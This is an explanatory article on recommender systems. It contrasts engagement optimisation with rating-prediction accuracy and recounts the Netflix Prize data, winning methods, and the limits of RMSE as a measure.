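# Engagement Optimisation in Recommender Systems and How It Differs from Rating Accuracy

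## What does a recommender system predict, and what is it trained to increase?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user. The items may be films, songs, posts, products or accounts to follow. A single service usually runs several recommender systems, with separate ones for the home page, the list beside a video, notifications and adverts. In *The Netflix Recommender System*, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) estimate that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours streamed on Netflix, with search accounting for the rest.

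A recommender system orders items by predicting something about each one. For years researchers mostly predicted ratings, such as how many stars a person would give a film. The Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest that ran from 2006 to 2009, made that version of the problem famous. Large platforms now mostly predict behaviour, such as whether a person will click, how long they will watch or whether they will reply, and arrange the screen to increase it. People confuse the two approaches partly because they share much of the same mathematics. In *Implicit data and collaborative filtering* (2013), an engineer then at Spotify complained that the prize had created an illusion that every recommender aims to predict 1-to-5 ratings with low error.

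### Stated opinions and recorded behaviour

Explicit feedback is an opinion the user states, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour the system records, such as a click, a play or minutes watched. If someone watches 84 minutes of a two-hour thriller and then gives it two stars, the stars are explicit feedback and the 84 minutes are implicit. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), would have recorded the 84 minutes as 0.7, the fraction watched.

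On a short-video app, most feedback comes from behaviour rather than ratings. A user might swipe through forty clips in ten minutes and rate none of them. One clip may bring up a survey question about whether it was worth her time, and her answer is explicit feedback. For the rest, the system has only a record of what she did, such as letting a 20-second recipe play twice or swiping a dance clip away after two seconds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates such records for more than half a million videos.

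Behavioural data is plentiful but hard to interpret. Hu and his co-authors built a television recommender from viewing logs alone. A viewer who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it, and a television may be on while its owner sleeps. Unlike an extra star in a rating, more viewing doesn't necessarily mean a stronger preference, since a person may watch a favourite film once but a series he merely likes every week. Hu and his colleagues therefore treated the amount of viewing as a sign of how confident to be that someone likes a programme, rather than of how much he likes it.

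Explicit and implicit feedback have also become harder to tell apart. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes users who know that an app records their "implicit" actions and who deliberately change those actions to influence what it shows them next. A tap on "like" states an opinion of sorts, yet platforms count it as engagement, which is the amount of use a system records, such as clicks, watch time, replies and time spent. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report on recommender design, instead places signals on scales from inferred to stated and from ambiguous to clear. A comment takes effort to write but is ambiguous on its own, because people also comment on things they hate.

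### From a huge catalogue to one screen

A platform can't run an elaborate model on every item each time someone opens the app, so it narrows the items down in stages. The first stage, candidate generation, cuts YouTube's billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, course material for engineers. This stage is quick and rough, and it may draw on several sources at once, such as videos like those the user has watched, items popular this week, or posts their friends liked.

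A heavier model then predicts the user's behaviour towards each surviving candidate: the probability that she clicks, the minutes she will watch if she does, perhaps the probability that she likes or shares it. A formula turns these predictions into a ranking score, the single number by which the system orders the candidates. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, give a simple example of such a formula. If the predictions for an item are $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_k$, its score is

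$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i s_i$$

where each weight $w_i$ sets how much one kind of predicted behaviour counts. The predictions are estimates, and later events show whether they were any good. The weights are a different sort of thing, because they express what the platform is after. About ten items reach the screen in Google's account, after a final re-ranking step that adjusts the list for other purposes, for instance to stop one channel from filling it.

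Generative models are starting to replace this cascade. *TGR* (2026) calls the cascade the common blueprint of the past decade and lists several newer models that take over one or more of its stages. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina and Ulianova, 2026) describes a single model that replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a pre-ranking stage and the final ranker on one part of Yandex Music. In a live experiment, the number of active users rose by 1.41%. The feed code that X (2026) released in May still runs retrieval first and ranking second. A model that merges the stages still needs a training target. Predicting the next track alone did not capture the preferences built into Yandex's production ranking objectives, so the engineers carried over the old target by training the new model to reproduce the scores of a larger ranking model.

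### Measuring error and measuring use

For star ratings the usual measure of accuracy is root mean square error, or RMSE: the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. Written out term by term, the definition in *The Environmental Impact of Ensemble Techniques in Recommender Systems* (2025) is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{(a_1 - p_1)^2 + (a_2 - p_2)^2 + \cdots + (a_n - p_n)^2}{n}}$$

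where $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the actual ratings, $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the predicted ones, and $n$ is how many pairs there are. Say a user gave three films 5, 3 and 1 stars, and the model had predicted 4, 3 and 3. The gaps are 1, 0 and −2, and their squares are 1, 0 and 4. The average of the squares is 5/3, or about 1.67, and its square root is about 1.29 stars. The one bad miss supplies four-fifths of the squared total, because squaring makes large errors count for disproportionately more than small ones. A perfect set of predictions would have an RMSE of zero.

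Measures of use have no such natural end point. Click-through rate is the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the system showed it, so 40 clicks from 1,000 showings is a rate of 4%. Response rates are generally low. The Knight First Amendment Institute puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Watch time is how long people play a video, and engineers may average it per showing or add it up per user or across a platform. Retention is the share of users who keep subscribing or returning after a set period. For a free app the period may be short, and *Enhancing Playback Performance in Video Recommender Systems* (2024) reports retention at one, seven and 30 days. Netflix looks at whether members keep paying.

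Engagement metrics do not necessarily rise and fall together. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) lists five for a test on the video feed of Huawei's browser, including click-through rate, average watch time and how often people play a video to the end. A 15-second clip is easier to finish than an hour-long lecture, but the lecture can add more watch time. At Netflix, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt thought that counting hours gave far too much credit to long television series, while counting distinct titles perhaps overcorrected in favour of films.

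### One video and four objectives

When someone says that a platform "optimises for" watch time, they may be referring to the loss used to train a model, the offline metric engineers check, the outcome of an A/B test, or the goal behind all three. The differences are easier to see in an invented example, in which a user has a squeaky bicycle brake and the platform has a ten-minute video about silencing it.

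The training loss measures prediction error, which training reduces. If the model predicts that a user will watch a video for four minutes and she watches for seven, the error is three minutes and the squared error is nine. Training then adjusts the model's internal settings so that its next prediction for a similar user and video is closer to seven. A record of her leaving after ten seconds would be just as usable, because training at this level favours accurate predictions whether the viewing time is long or short.

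An offline metric is a score computed on recorded data, without showing new recommendations to anyone. Netflix's engineers might have 100 variants of a ranking model, each trained only on data from more than two days ago. Each variant ranks the catalogue for a sample of members, and the engineers check where it placed the titles those members played in the last two days. A variant that ranks the brake video fourth for our user gets a reciprocal rank of 1/4, and one that ranks it second gets 1/2. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over members.

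Because the record comes from the old system, a new variant would get no credit for finding her a better, two-minute video on the same repair, since she never had the chance to play it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt said they relied on offline experiments "for lack of a better option" and found them less predictive of live results than they would have liked. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, still call the link between offline and online results a critical challenge, although their experiment at the retailer OTTO found offline metrics that tracked click-through rate and units sold.

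An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users to versions of a product and compares outcomes. Some users now get the new ranking, and some of them see the brake video higher up. The engineers don't track that video in particular but compare hours watched, or the share of members who stay, between whole groups. Netflix ran its tests for two to six months, and retention was still hard to change or measure. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculated that if half the members stay, a test needs roughly two million people in each group to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. They had seen that viewing time rose and fell with retention, so they also judged algorithms on viewing time.

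The user wants to stop her brake squeaking, while the company wants her subscription or the revenue from showing her adverts. If the video explains the fix in minute two and she closes the app to try it, she has got what she needed, but the video scores badly on watch time. It would score better if she watched all ten minutes and the brake still squeaked. The log does not record user utility, which is how much an item or session benefits her, as distinct from how much she uses it.

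Watch time is a proxy here, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. The Knight essay explains why platforms rely on proxies in practice: aims such as revenue or keeping users happy are of little help in deciding what to show one person at one moment, whereas engagement can be used to judge every post. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that a subscription business keeps the proxy fairly close to what members value, because members can cancel at any time and so revenue should follow the value they get. They do not directly test this argument about incentives, and people also keep paying out of habit.

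YouTube's ranking system is a real example with all four parts. Wu and colleagues trained it to reduce errors in predicting clicks and later rewards, checked it offline on videos that the system had promoted at random, and ran A/B tests with long-term user satisfaction as the stated goal. The system credits a video only with the value it adds beyond what the user would later have got from YouTube if she had left the list without clicking. When the engineers removed that subtraction, the satisfaction metric for watch-page recommendations rose by 0.2%, which a team responsible only for that page would have counted as a success, but the metric for YouTube as a whole fell by 0.46%.

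### Accurate predictions and poor targets

Rating accuracy measures how well a system predicts users' opinions, whereas engagement optimisation selects the display expected to produce the most behaviour. They differ in two ways that are easily confused. The first is whether the system predicts opinions or behaviour. The second, more important difference is that rating accuracy is a measure of prediction error, while engagement is a target that the system acts to increase.

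Engagement systems still need accurate predictions. *Generative Regression Based Watch Time Prediction for Short-Video Recommendation* (2024) describes a model that its engineers tested on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. In offline tests, they scored it partly by mean absolute error (the average size of its errors), a measure closely related to RMSE. On one benchmark dataset, that error fell by about 4%. In the app, the ranking stage used the model's predictions to increase viewing time by favouring the videos with the highest predicted watch times. Viewing time rose by 0.129% over a six-day A/B test.

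Accuracy of this kind does not make up for a badly chosen target. Suppose two videos cover the same subject. One has a lurid, misleading thumbnail; 9% of the people who see it click, and most of those who click leave within seconds. The other has an honest thumbnail; 3% click, and they are glad they did. Even if a model predicts both rates exactly, a system that ranks by predicted clicks will put the misleading video first. More training data would not change this, because the predictions are already correct. Google's *Scoring*, from the same engineering course, compares machine learning to "a mischievous genie" that will learn whatever objective it is given, and lists clickbait and overly long videos among the hazards.

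## What did the Netflix Prize ask for, and how was it won?

The Netflix Prize asked contestants to predict star ratings that Netflix had withheld. Netflix was then mainly a DVD rental company, and its recommender, Cinematch, suggested films by predicting how much each customer would like them. Netflix (2006) offered a million dollars to the team whose predictions had an RMSE at least 10% below Cinematch's. The contest opened on 2 October 2006 and would run for at least five years if nobody won, with a yearly Progress Prize of 50,000 dollars in the meantime. Winners had to publish their methods in enough detail for others to reproduce them.

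### The data and the hidden scores

Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 users had given to 17,770 films between 1998 and 2005. Each record held a user number, a film, a date and a whole number of stars from 1 to 5. A table with a row for every user and a column for every film would have more than 8.5 billion cells, and the ratings would fill about 1.2% of them. The ratings were spread very unevenly. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, report that the average user had rated 209 films, while five users had rated more than 10,000 each. Almost half of all users had rated *Miss Congeniality*, while one film had only three ratings.

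Netflix built the evaluation data from the last nine films each user had rated, or fewer for users with under 18 ratings (Koren, 2009, *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*). It split these ratings, about 4.2 million in total, at random into three nearly equal sets.

| Set | Ratings | What contestants could see |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,408,395 | The ratings themselves, as part of the released data |
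| Quiz | 1,408,342 | Only the RMSE of each submission, on a public leaderboard |
| Test | 1,408,789 | Nothing until the contest was over |

Netflix chose recent ratings because a recommender has to predict later opinions from earlier ones. Taking nine ratings per person also stopped the people who rated the most films from dominating the score. Ratings chosen this way were harder to predict than the bulk of the data. Predicting every rating by the film's average gives an RMSE of 1.0104 on the training ratings and 1.0528 on the probe set.

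Contestants sent in predictions for the quiz and test sets together, without knowing which ratings belonged to which. Netflix hid the test scores because every published score gives away a little about the answers, and a team that submits often enough can tune its system to them. The winners did tune theirs to the quiz set, quite openly. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, give the algebra. To find the best weights for combining several sets of predictions, they needed the sum of each prediction $x$ times the true rating $y$, and they didn't have the true ratings. But

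$$\sum xy = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sum y^2 + \sum x^2 - \sum (y-x)^2\right]$$

The team could compute the second term from its own predictions and the first from the spread of the quiz ratings, which was public. The third is the total squared error, which Netflix supplied whenever it reported an RMSE. The leaderboard therefore let the team fit weights to ratings it had never seen. The team estimated that doing this with 800 sets of predictions would make the quiz RMSE about 0.0007 lower than the test RMSE. That gap is tiny, but teams near the top were competing over differences of 0.0001.

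### The scores to beat

Cinematch, trained on the released data alone, scored 0.9514 on the quiz set and 0.9525 on the test set. The prize threshold was 90% of the test score, or 0.8572. Many accounts give 0.8563 instead, including *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010), a memoir by a member of the runner-up team. That figure is 90% of Cinematch's score on the quiz set, the only set on which teams could see their own scores.

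Feuerverger and colleagues report that predicting the overall average for every rating gives an RMSE of 1.1296 on the probe set. Predicting each film's own average gives 1.0540 on the quiz set. Cinematch's RMSE was already about 0.10 lower than that of film averages, and the contest required a further reduction of nearly the same size.

### Offsets and dates

The winning methods begin with a baseline that ignores personal taste. It starts from the average of all ratings, adds an offset for the user and adds another for the film:

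$$b_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i$$

In Koren's example, the overall average rating is 3.7 stars. *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than an average film, and Joe, a harsh critic, tends to give 0.3 stars less than an average user. The baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5, or 3.9 stars.

A plain average is a poor estimate of an offset when it is based on few ratings. Koren's simplest remedy was to add up how far a film's ratings lie from the overall average and divide by the number of ratings plus 25. A film with five ratings, all one star above average, then gets an offset of 5/30, or 0.17. A film with 500 such ratings gets 500/525, or 0.95. This pull towards zero is a form of regularisation, a general name for techniques that keep a model from fitting limited data too closely.

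Offsets also change over time. Koren gave each film a separate adjustment for each of 30 periods of about ten weeks, since a film can come back into favour when one of its actors appears in something new. He let each user's offset drift gradually and jump on particular days, because a person's ratings on a single day tend to cluster around one value, perhaps because of mood or because someone else in the household is using the account. An adjustment for one day can't be applied to another, but it reduces how much a day of unusually high ratings distorts the estimate of the user's lasting habits.

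After one more refinement, which let users stretch or compress the rating scale, this model scored 0.9555 on the quiz set, against Cinematch's 0.9514. It contains only main effects, which describe the user or the film separately and don't match one to the other. On any given day it would rank the whole catalogue in the same order for practically everybody, because a user's offset moves all her predictions up or down together. A system could therefore nearly match Cinematch's accuracy without personalising its recommendations. Using the variance of 1.274 that Töscher and colleagues give, this model accounts for about 28% of the variance in the quiz ratings and Cinematch for about 29%.

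Piotte and Chabbert (2009), in *The Pragmatic Theory solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, noticed that the number of films a user rated on the same day (as many as 5,446 for one user) helps predict the ratings. When Koren let each film's offset depend on that count, the baseline's RMSE fell from 0.9555 to 0.9278, well past Cinematch, even though the baseline still didn't match users to films.

The winners disagreed somewhat about why this works. Piotte and Chabbert thought a long burst of rating meant that the user had seen many of the films months or years before, and that people rate a remembered film differently from one they watched last night. Koren suspected that people in a burst pick out the films that stuck in their minds, so a film that its fans remember and everyone else forgets will collect mostly high ratings. In support, he pointed out that most of the benefit vanishes once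 a model accounts for the user's tastes. In one of his fuller models, the same adjustment lowered the RMSE only from 0.8885 to 0.8870. He still called his explanation a hypothesis and wanted it tested further.

### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation supplies the missing match between person and film. It describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers, called factors, and predicts a high rating when the two lists agree. If $p_u$ is the user's list and $q_i$ the film's, the predicted rating is

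$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + q_i \cdot p_u$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose there are only two factors, and the first happens to track romance and the second spectacle. Let *Titanic* be (1.2, 0.6), and let Joe, who dislikes romance but likes spectacle, be (−0.8, 0.5). The dot product is 1.2 × (−0.8) + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.66, which lowers his predicted rating from the baseline of 3.9 stars to 3.24. A second user with the same baseline but factors (0.7, 0.2) has a dot product of 0.84 + 0.12 = 0.96 and a predicted rating of 4.86.

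Nobody decides in advance what the factors mean. The computer starts with small random numbers and adjusts them to reduce a regularised squared loss:

$$\sum_{\text{known } r_{ui}} \left(r_{ui} - \hat{r}_{ui}\right)^2 + \lambda \left( \sum_u b_u^2 + \sum_i b_i^2 + \sum_u \lVert p_u \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert q_i \rVert^2 \right)$$

The first part is the squared error over only the ratings that exist. The second part penalises large offsets and factors, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A model with 200 factors for each user and film has nearly 100 million factor values to set, almost one for every rating in the data. Without the penalty, it could memorise the ratings it was trained on and predict new ones badly.

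The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, takes the ratings one at a time. If Joe gave *Titanic* 3 stars, the prediction of 3.24 was 0.24 too high, so the method adjusts both lists slightly to lower their dot product. With a step size of 0.008, one of the values Koren used, this single rating lowers the prediction to about 3.235. The method then moves to the next rating, and it goes through the whole collection dozens of times.

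Some of the resulting factors made sense to people. Sill found one with the *American Pie* films at one end and *Citizen Kane* at the other, and another that separated romantic comedies from *Star Trek*. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) acknowledge in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* that other factors may be completely uninterpretable.

The technique caught on after Brandyn Webb, competing as "Simon Funk", jumped to fourth place and explained his method on his website. He reached 0.8914 on the quiz set. Koren's most accurate version, which let both tastes and offsets change over time, scored 0.8777 with 200 factors and only slightly better, 0.8762, with 2,000.

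### Boltzmann machines and blending

A restricted Boltzmann machine is a small neural network with two layers, one holding a user's known ratings and the other holding hidden units that can be on or off. Each pattern of ratings makes some hidden units more likely to be on, and these units in turn give a probability for each possible rating of a film the user has not rated. If the network gives one to five stars probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20%, the average of 3.6 stars can serve as the prediction. Training adjusts the connections between the layers until the hidden units reproduce the ratings people gave.

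The best such machine Koren knew of scored 0.8928 by itself, worse than his factor models. Contestants valued it because it made different mistakes from those models. For the same reason, they kept nearest-neighbour models, which predict a rating from the user's ratings of similar films.

When models make different mistakes, averaging their predictions partly cancels the errors. Suppose two films have true ratings of 4 and 2. One model predicts 4.5 and 2.5, another predicts 3.5 and 2.5, and each has an RMSE of 0.5. Their averages are 4.0 and 2.5, with an RMSE of about 0.35. Averaging could not help with the second film because both models overrated it. The contestants called this blending, and they learned the weights from the data instead of weighting every model equally.

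BellKor, a team from AT&T's research laboratory, won the first Progress Prize in 2007 with a blend of more than 100 models and a quiz score of 0.8712. With blending, a model that predicted very poorly by itself could still be useful if it improved the combined prediction. Sill's favourite example used only the day of the week, because people rated films slightly lower on Mondays. Sill also let the blend's weights vary with how many ratings a user or film had, which improved his team's score by more than 0.0010. Töscher and colleagues stopped training each model when the blend was most accurate, even though the individual model had by then become less accurate.

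The final blend combined about 820 sets of predictions, many of them already blends. Töscher and colleagues found that 18 were enough to pass the 10% mark on the quiz set, but 11 of those were themselves blends, so the number of underlying models was well above 18. The number of models probably mattered less than people tend to think. Sill reports that Piotte and Chabbert built one integrated model that scored 0.8713, more than four-fifths of the way from Cinematch's score to the winning quiz score, though not enough to win the prize. Piotte and Chabbert said that some of what they had tried would be of no use in a working recommender.

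### A tie on the test set

On 26 June 2009 three leading teams, now merged as BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, posted a quiz score of 0.8558. That set off a 30-day last call for everyone else. Their rivals merged too, and about 30 people, Sill among them, formed a team called The Ensemble. Netflix's announcement, quoted in *$1M Netflix Prize goes to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos* (2009), times the winning entry at 18:18:28 UTC on 26 July. The Ensemble's last entry arrived about 20 minutes later. (The 24 minutes in the press release from Netflix (2009) is the time that remained before the contest closed, which some reports took for the gap between the two teams.)

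The Ensemble led BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos on the leaderboard, with an error of 0.8553 to 0.8554. On the hidden test set both teams scored 0.8567. The rules rounded scores to four decimal places and settled ties in favour of the earlier entry, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the million dollars. Feuerverger and colleagues report the test scores to six decimal places, 0.856704 for the winners and 0.856714 for The Ensemble, so the winners were also ahead by a hundred-thousandth of a star before rounding.

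A test score of 0.8567 is 10.06% below Cinematch's 0.9525. The typical error fell by 0.096, or about a tenth of a star, on a scale that allowed only whole stars. The gain looks larger as a share of variance, since the winning blend explained about 43% of the variance in the quiz set's ratings, up from Cinematch's 29%. Feuerverger and colleagues thought this was close to the best anyone could do with these data, because people do not rate consistently, but they did not calculate the limit. RMSE does not measure how much a tenth of a star mattered to someone choosing a film.

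On the day of the award, Netflix announced a second contest, about members who rarely or never rate films. Contestants would have had to work from members' ages, postcodes and the films they had chosen. Netflix cancelled the contest for fear of legal trouble, after Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov argued that someone could identify individual customers in the supposedly anonymous ratings.

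## What did the prize's error measure capture, and what did it miss?

The fall in RMSE during the Netflix Prize was good evidence that people have stable tastes in films. A model could lower its error only by finding patterns in old ratings that still held in later ones. The winning blend explained about 43% of the variance in the withheld quiz ratings. Tuning could account for very little of this, because every team faced the same test and Netflix kept the deciding scores secret.

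RMSE was also convenient. Steck and Xin (2010), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Framework and its Variants for Training Top-k Recommender Systems*, name how little computation RMSE needs as one of its main advantages. Researchers can calculate the error for each known rating separately and use the same quantity for both training and testing. According to the primer *Recommender Systems* (2023), they relied on error measures for almost two decades before the field came to treat recommendation mainly as ranking.

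### Putting films in the right order

Perfect predictions would also put a user's films in the right order. Among imperfect models, though, the one with the lower RMSE may produce the worse order. Here are two invented models and three films that a user would rate 5, 4 and 1:

| | True rating | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 5 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Film B | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Film C | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
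| RMSE | | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Model Y is off by a whole star on every film, but it ranks all three correctly. Model X has less than half Model Y's error and wrongly ranks film B first, so Model Y picks the better film if the screen has room for only one. Model X's mistake is mild here because the user still gets a four-star film, and both models would pick the same pair if there were room for two.

A model can put two films in the wrong order when its errors on them differ by more than the gap between their true ratings. Model X rated film A 0.6 stars too low and film B 0.5 stars too high, a combined error of 1.1 stars, so it reversed two films that were one star apart. The winning blend had an RMSE of 0.8567, and errors of that size in opposite directions could reverse two films as much as 1.7 stars apart.

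Some improvements in RMSE cannot change a user's list. For instance, a better estimate of her offset can lower the error considerably, but it shifts all her predictions by the same amount, so her films stay in the same order. RMSE also gives errors on bad films the same weight as errors on good ones. Correcting a prediction from 2.5 to 1.5 stars for a film she would hate lowers RMSE, although the film would not be near the top of her list either way.

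Precision and recall measure the top of the list directly. Precision is the share of the top N items that are relevant to the user, and recall is the share of all her relevant items that appear in the top N. Suppose she would give five stars to 20 films in the catalogue, and four of them are among the ten on her screen. Precision is then 4/10 and recall is 4/20. Both denominators are fixed for a given user and list length, so the system with higher recall also has higher precision.

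Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin (2010), in *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks*, compared several well-known algorithms on how well they chose a short list of recommendations. Their test hides a five-star rating that a user gave a film, then mixes that film with 1,000 others the user has not rated. The algorithm ranks all 1,001 films and succeeds if the hidden one is in the top N. With a top ten, random ordering would succeed about 1% of the time. Improvements in RMSE often brought no improvement on this test, and a simple method that gave everybody the same recommendations did almost as well as the sophisticated ones. The test is somewhat harsh, because the user might love some of the 1,000 unrated films, and an algorithm gets no credit for ranking those first.

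Koren (2008) had reached a more favourable conclusion two years earlier. He introduced a top-K test (K plays the same part as N) and found that small reductions in RMSE could noticeably improve the few films at the top. Both findings can be true. The models that did well in 2008 used which films a person had rated as well as the stars, and that extra information may have improved the lists more than the fall in RMSE would suggest. Cremonesi and his co-authors compared more varied methods, and when two methods are quite different, the gap in their RMSE is a poor guide to which produces the better list. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) also found no evidence of a strong correlation between gains in RMSE and gains in the quality of recommendations. It suggests that the gains in RMSE may be confined to popular items and heavy users, with no benefit to the overall ranking.

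Steck (2013), in *Evaluation of recommendations*, attributed most of the disagreement between rating-prediction tests and ranking tests to the data they use. Rating-prediction tests use only the films a person has rated, while ranking tests usually cover the whole catalogue.

### Films people had chosen to rate

Netflix told contestants which films each user had rated and asked them to predict only how many stars the user gave. A working recommender has to choose among films the user has not rated, including many the user would never have picked. Accuracy on rated films reliably indicates accuracy on the rest only if ratings are missing at random. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) explains that, under this condition, the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on its value or on the value of any other missing rating. If people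 mostly watch films they expect to like and then rate what they watched, low ratings will be missing more often than high ones, which makes the data "missing not at random".

Researchers can check this by asking people to rate items they did not choose. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports such a test with users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, in August and September 2006. Each participant rated ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. The main analysis covers 5,400 people who had also rated at least ten songs in ordinary use. Four- and five-star ratings were much less common among the random songs than among the songs people had chosen to rate. The short clips do not seem to explain the difference, because in about 1,700 cases the same person had rated the same song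 both in the study and in ordinary use, and the two ratings agreed well.

About 65% of participants said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Some 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. These answers don't fully explain the pattern, because they suggest that LaunchCast should have held many one-star ratings, and it held few. This is probably because users could steer their stations towards music they liked, so the songs they hated seldom came on.

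The researchers set aside 400 of the 5,400 participants and used their ratings to estimate the chance that a listener's rating of a song would appear in the ordinary data. The chance was 1.4% if she would give the song one star, 1.1% for two stars, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. A listener who would give each of the five ratings to 200 of the 1,000 songs has a true average of 3. At these rates, LaunchCast would record about 68 of her ratings, including 45 five-star ratings, and their average would be about 4.4.

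This skewed data led to bad predictions. Marlin and his colleagues trained a standard model, which sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes, on the ratings people had volunteered. Its mean absolute error on the random songs was 1.21 stars, which fell to 0.71 when they built the estimated chances into the model. Making the uncorrected model more complex helped it fit the volunteered ratings but made its predictions for the random songs slightly worse. The correction depended heavily on having some random ratings. When the model adjusted the chances itself, even with the estimates as a guide, the improvement was much smaller.

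The choice of test data could also change which model performed best. Marlin and Zemel compared five methods on the LaunchCast data, once on songs that listeners had chosen to rate and once on random songs. The uncorrected group model made the best predictions for the self-chosen songs, while two models that allowed for missing ratings did best on the random ones. Anyone who tested only on self-chosen songs, as was usual, would have picked a worse model for recommending unfamiliar music.

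Netflix's data include no random sample, so nobody can repeat the comparison with them. They have a similarly high proportion of good ratings, and Feuerverger and colleagues show that the most-rated films also tend to have higher averages. The 1,000 most-rated films, under 6% of the catalogue, received about 62.5% of the ratings in the training data. Since RMSE counts every rating equally, the score depends largely on these popular films. A system could be quite poor at predicting ratings for obscure films and still do well, even though customers most need advice about those films.

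Steck (2010), in *Training and Testing of Recommender Systems on Data Missing not at Random*, proposed corrections for both training and testing. For training, he treated the absence of a rating as weak evidence that the user would not like the film. In the version that Steck and Xin describe, every pair of user and film gets an imaginary rating of two stars, which counts for very little. Leaving out the usual penalty on large factors, training then minimises

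$$\sum_{\text{known } r_{ui}} \left(r_{ui} - \hat{r}_{ui}\right)^2 + w \sum_{\text{all } u,i} \left(2 - \hat{r}_{ui}\right)^2$$

where $r_{ui}$ is the user's actual rating, $\hat{r}_{ui}$ is the prediction and $w$ is the small weight on the imaginary ratings. Take $w$ = 0.005, the largest weight they list. If a user gave a film five stars, the imaginary two stars barely matter, and the best compromise for that pair alone is about 4.99. For a film she has not rated, the imaginary rating is the only direct evidence, so her prediction drifts towards two stars unless her other ratings and other people's pull it up. There are so many unrated pairs that these tiny weights add up. Across the 8.5 billion cells of the Netflix table they amount to about 43 million full ratings, against 100 million real ones.

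The formula still uses squared error, but adds it up over a different set of films than the Netflix Prize did. This fits Steck's later conclusion that the data matter more than the choice between rating and ranking. On the Netflix data, Steck and Xin trained an ordinary matrix factorisation model with a respectable RMSE of 0.922 on the probe set. When they ranked unrated films as well, the model had lower recall than a list of the most-rated films. Adding the imaginary ratings improved recall considerably.

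Testing has the same difficulty, because a test on Netflix data can only use the five-star ratings that people actually gave. Steck therefore measured recall for those films alone. This estimate is unbiased if five-star ratings are missing at random and lower ratings are missing more often, in any pattern. That is a weaker assumption than the usual one, but Steck and Xin acknowledge that they could not verify it, so they tried several alternatives, such as supposing that people are more likely to rate a film they love if it is already popular. The bestseller list did badly under the most extreme alternatives. Training with a small positive weight still gave the best recall in every case, so the argument for the correction doesn't depend on one guess about why ratings are missing.

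Researchers recognised at the time that predicting who would rate a film was a separate problem. KDD Cup 2007, a data-mining competition built on the Netflix data, included a task called "Who Rated What in 2006?", in which contestants had to predict which users had rated which films that year. In ERCIM News, the magazine of a European research consortium, the winning team reports an RMSE of 0.256, where 1 stands for a rating and 0 for none. Predicting zero every time gave 0.279. The square of that number, 0.078, is the share of user-film pairs in which the user had rated the film. Predicting 0.078 for every pair would have lowered the error to 0.268, so the winners improved only modestly on a constant guess.

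### Films that divide opinion

Suppose half of a film's audience gives it one star and the other half gives it five, and a model has no way of telling the two groups apart. If it predicts $p$ stars for everyone, its average squared error is

$$\frac{(1-p)^2 + (5-p)^2}{2} = 4 + (p-3)^2$$

which is smallest when $p$ is 3. The best available prediction is a rating that nobody gave, and its RMSE is two stars. Predicting five for everybody would be exactly right for half the audience and still have a worse RMSE, about 2.83.

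Predicting the mean rating gives the lowest squared error, but it causes trouble when a system ranks films by that prediction. A film that everyone considers a mild 3.5 will rank above a divisive film with a lower mean, even if half the audience would give the divisive film five stars. Whether that is a bad outcome depends on the viewer. Somebody with one free evening may prefer the safe film, while somebody who can switch off after ten minutes has little to lose by trying the divisive one. A single predicted number doesn't show the viewer which kind of film it is. Some of the contestants' models, such as the Boltzmann machines, did contain that information, but the contest asked for only one number per film.

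A better model can reduce the problem by learning which viewers belong to which half. If people who love one deadpan comedy also love others, the model can predict ratings closer to five for them and closer to one for everyone else. The contestants never managed this very well for *Napoleon Dynamite*, a 2004 independent comedy with a cult following. Len Bertoni, a leading contestant, told the *New York Times* that his predictions for it were off by an average of 1.2 stars, compared with about 0.8 for ordinary hits such as *Lethal Weapon*. He also struggled to predict ratings for films including *Lost in Translation*, *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *Kill Bill: Volume 1*.

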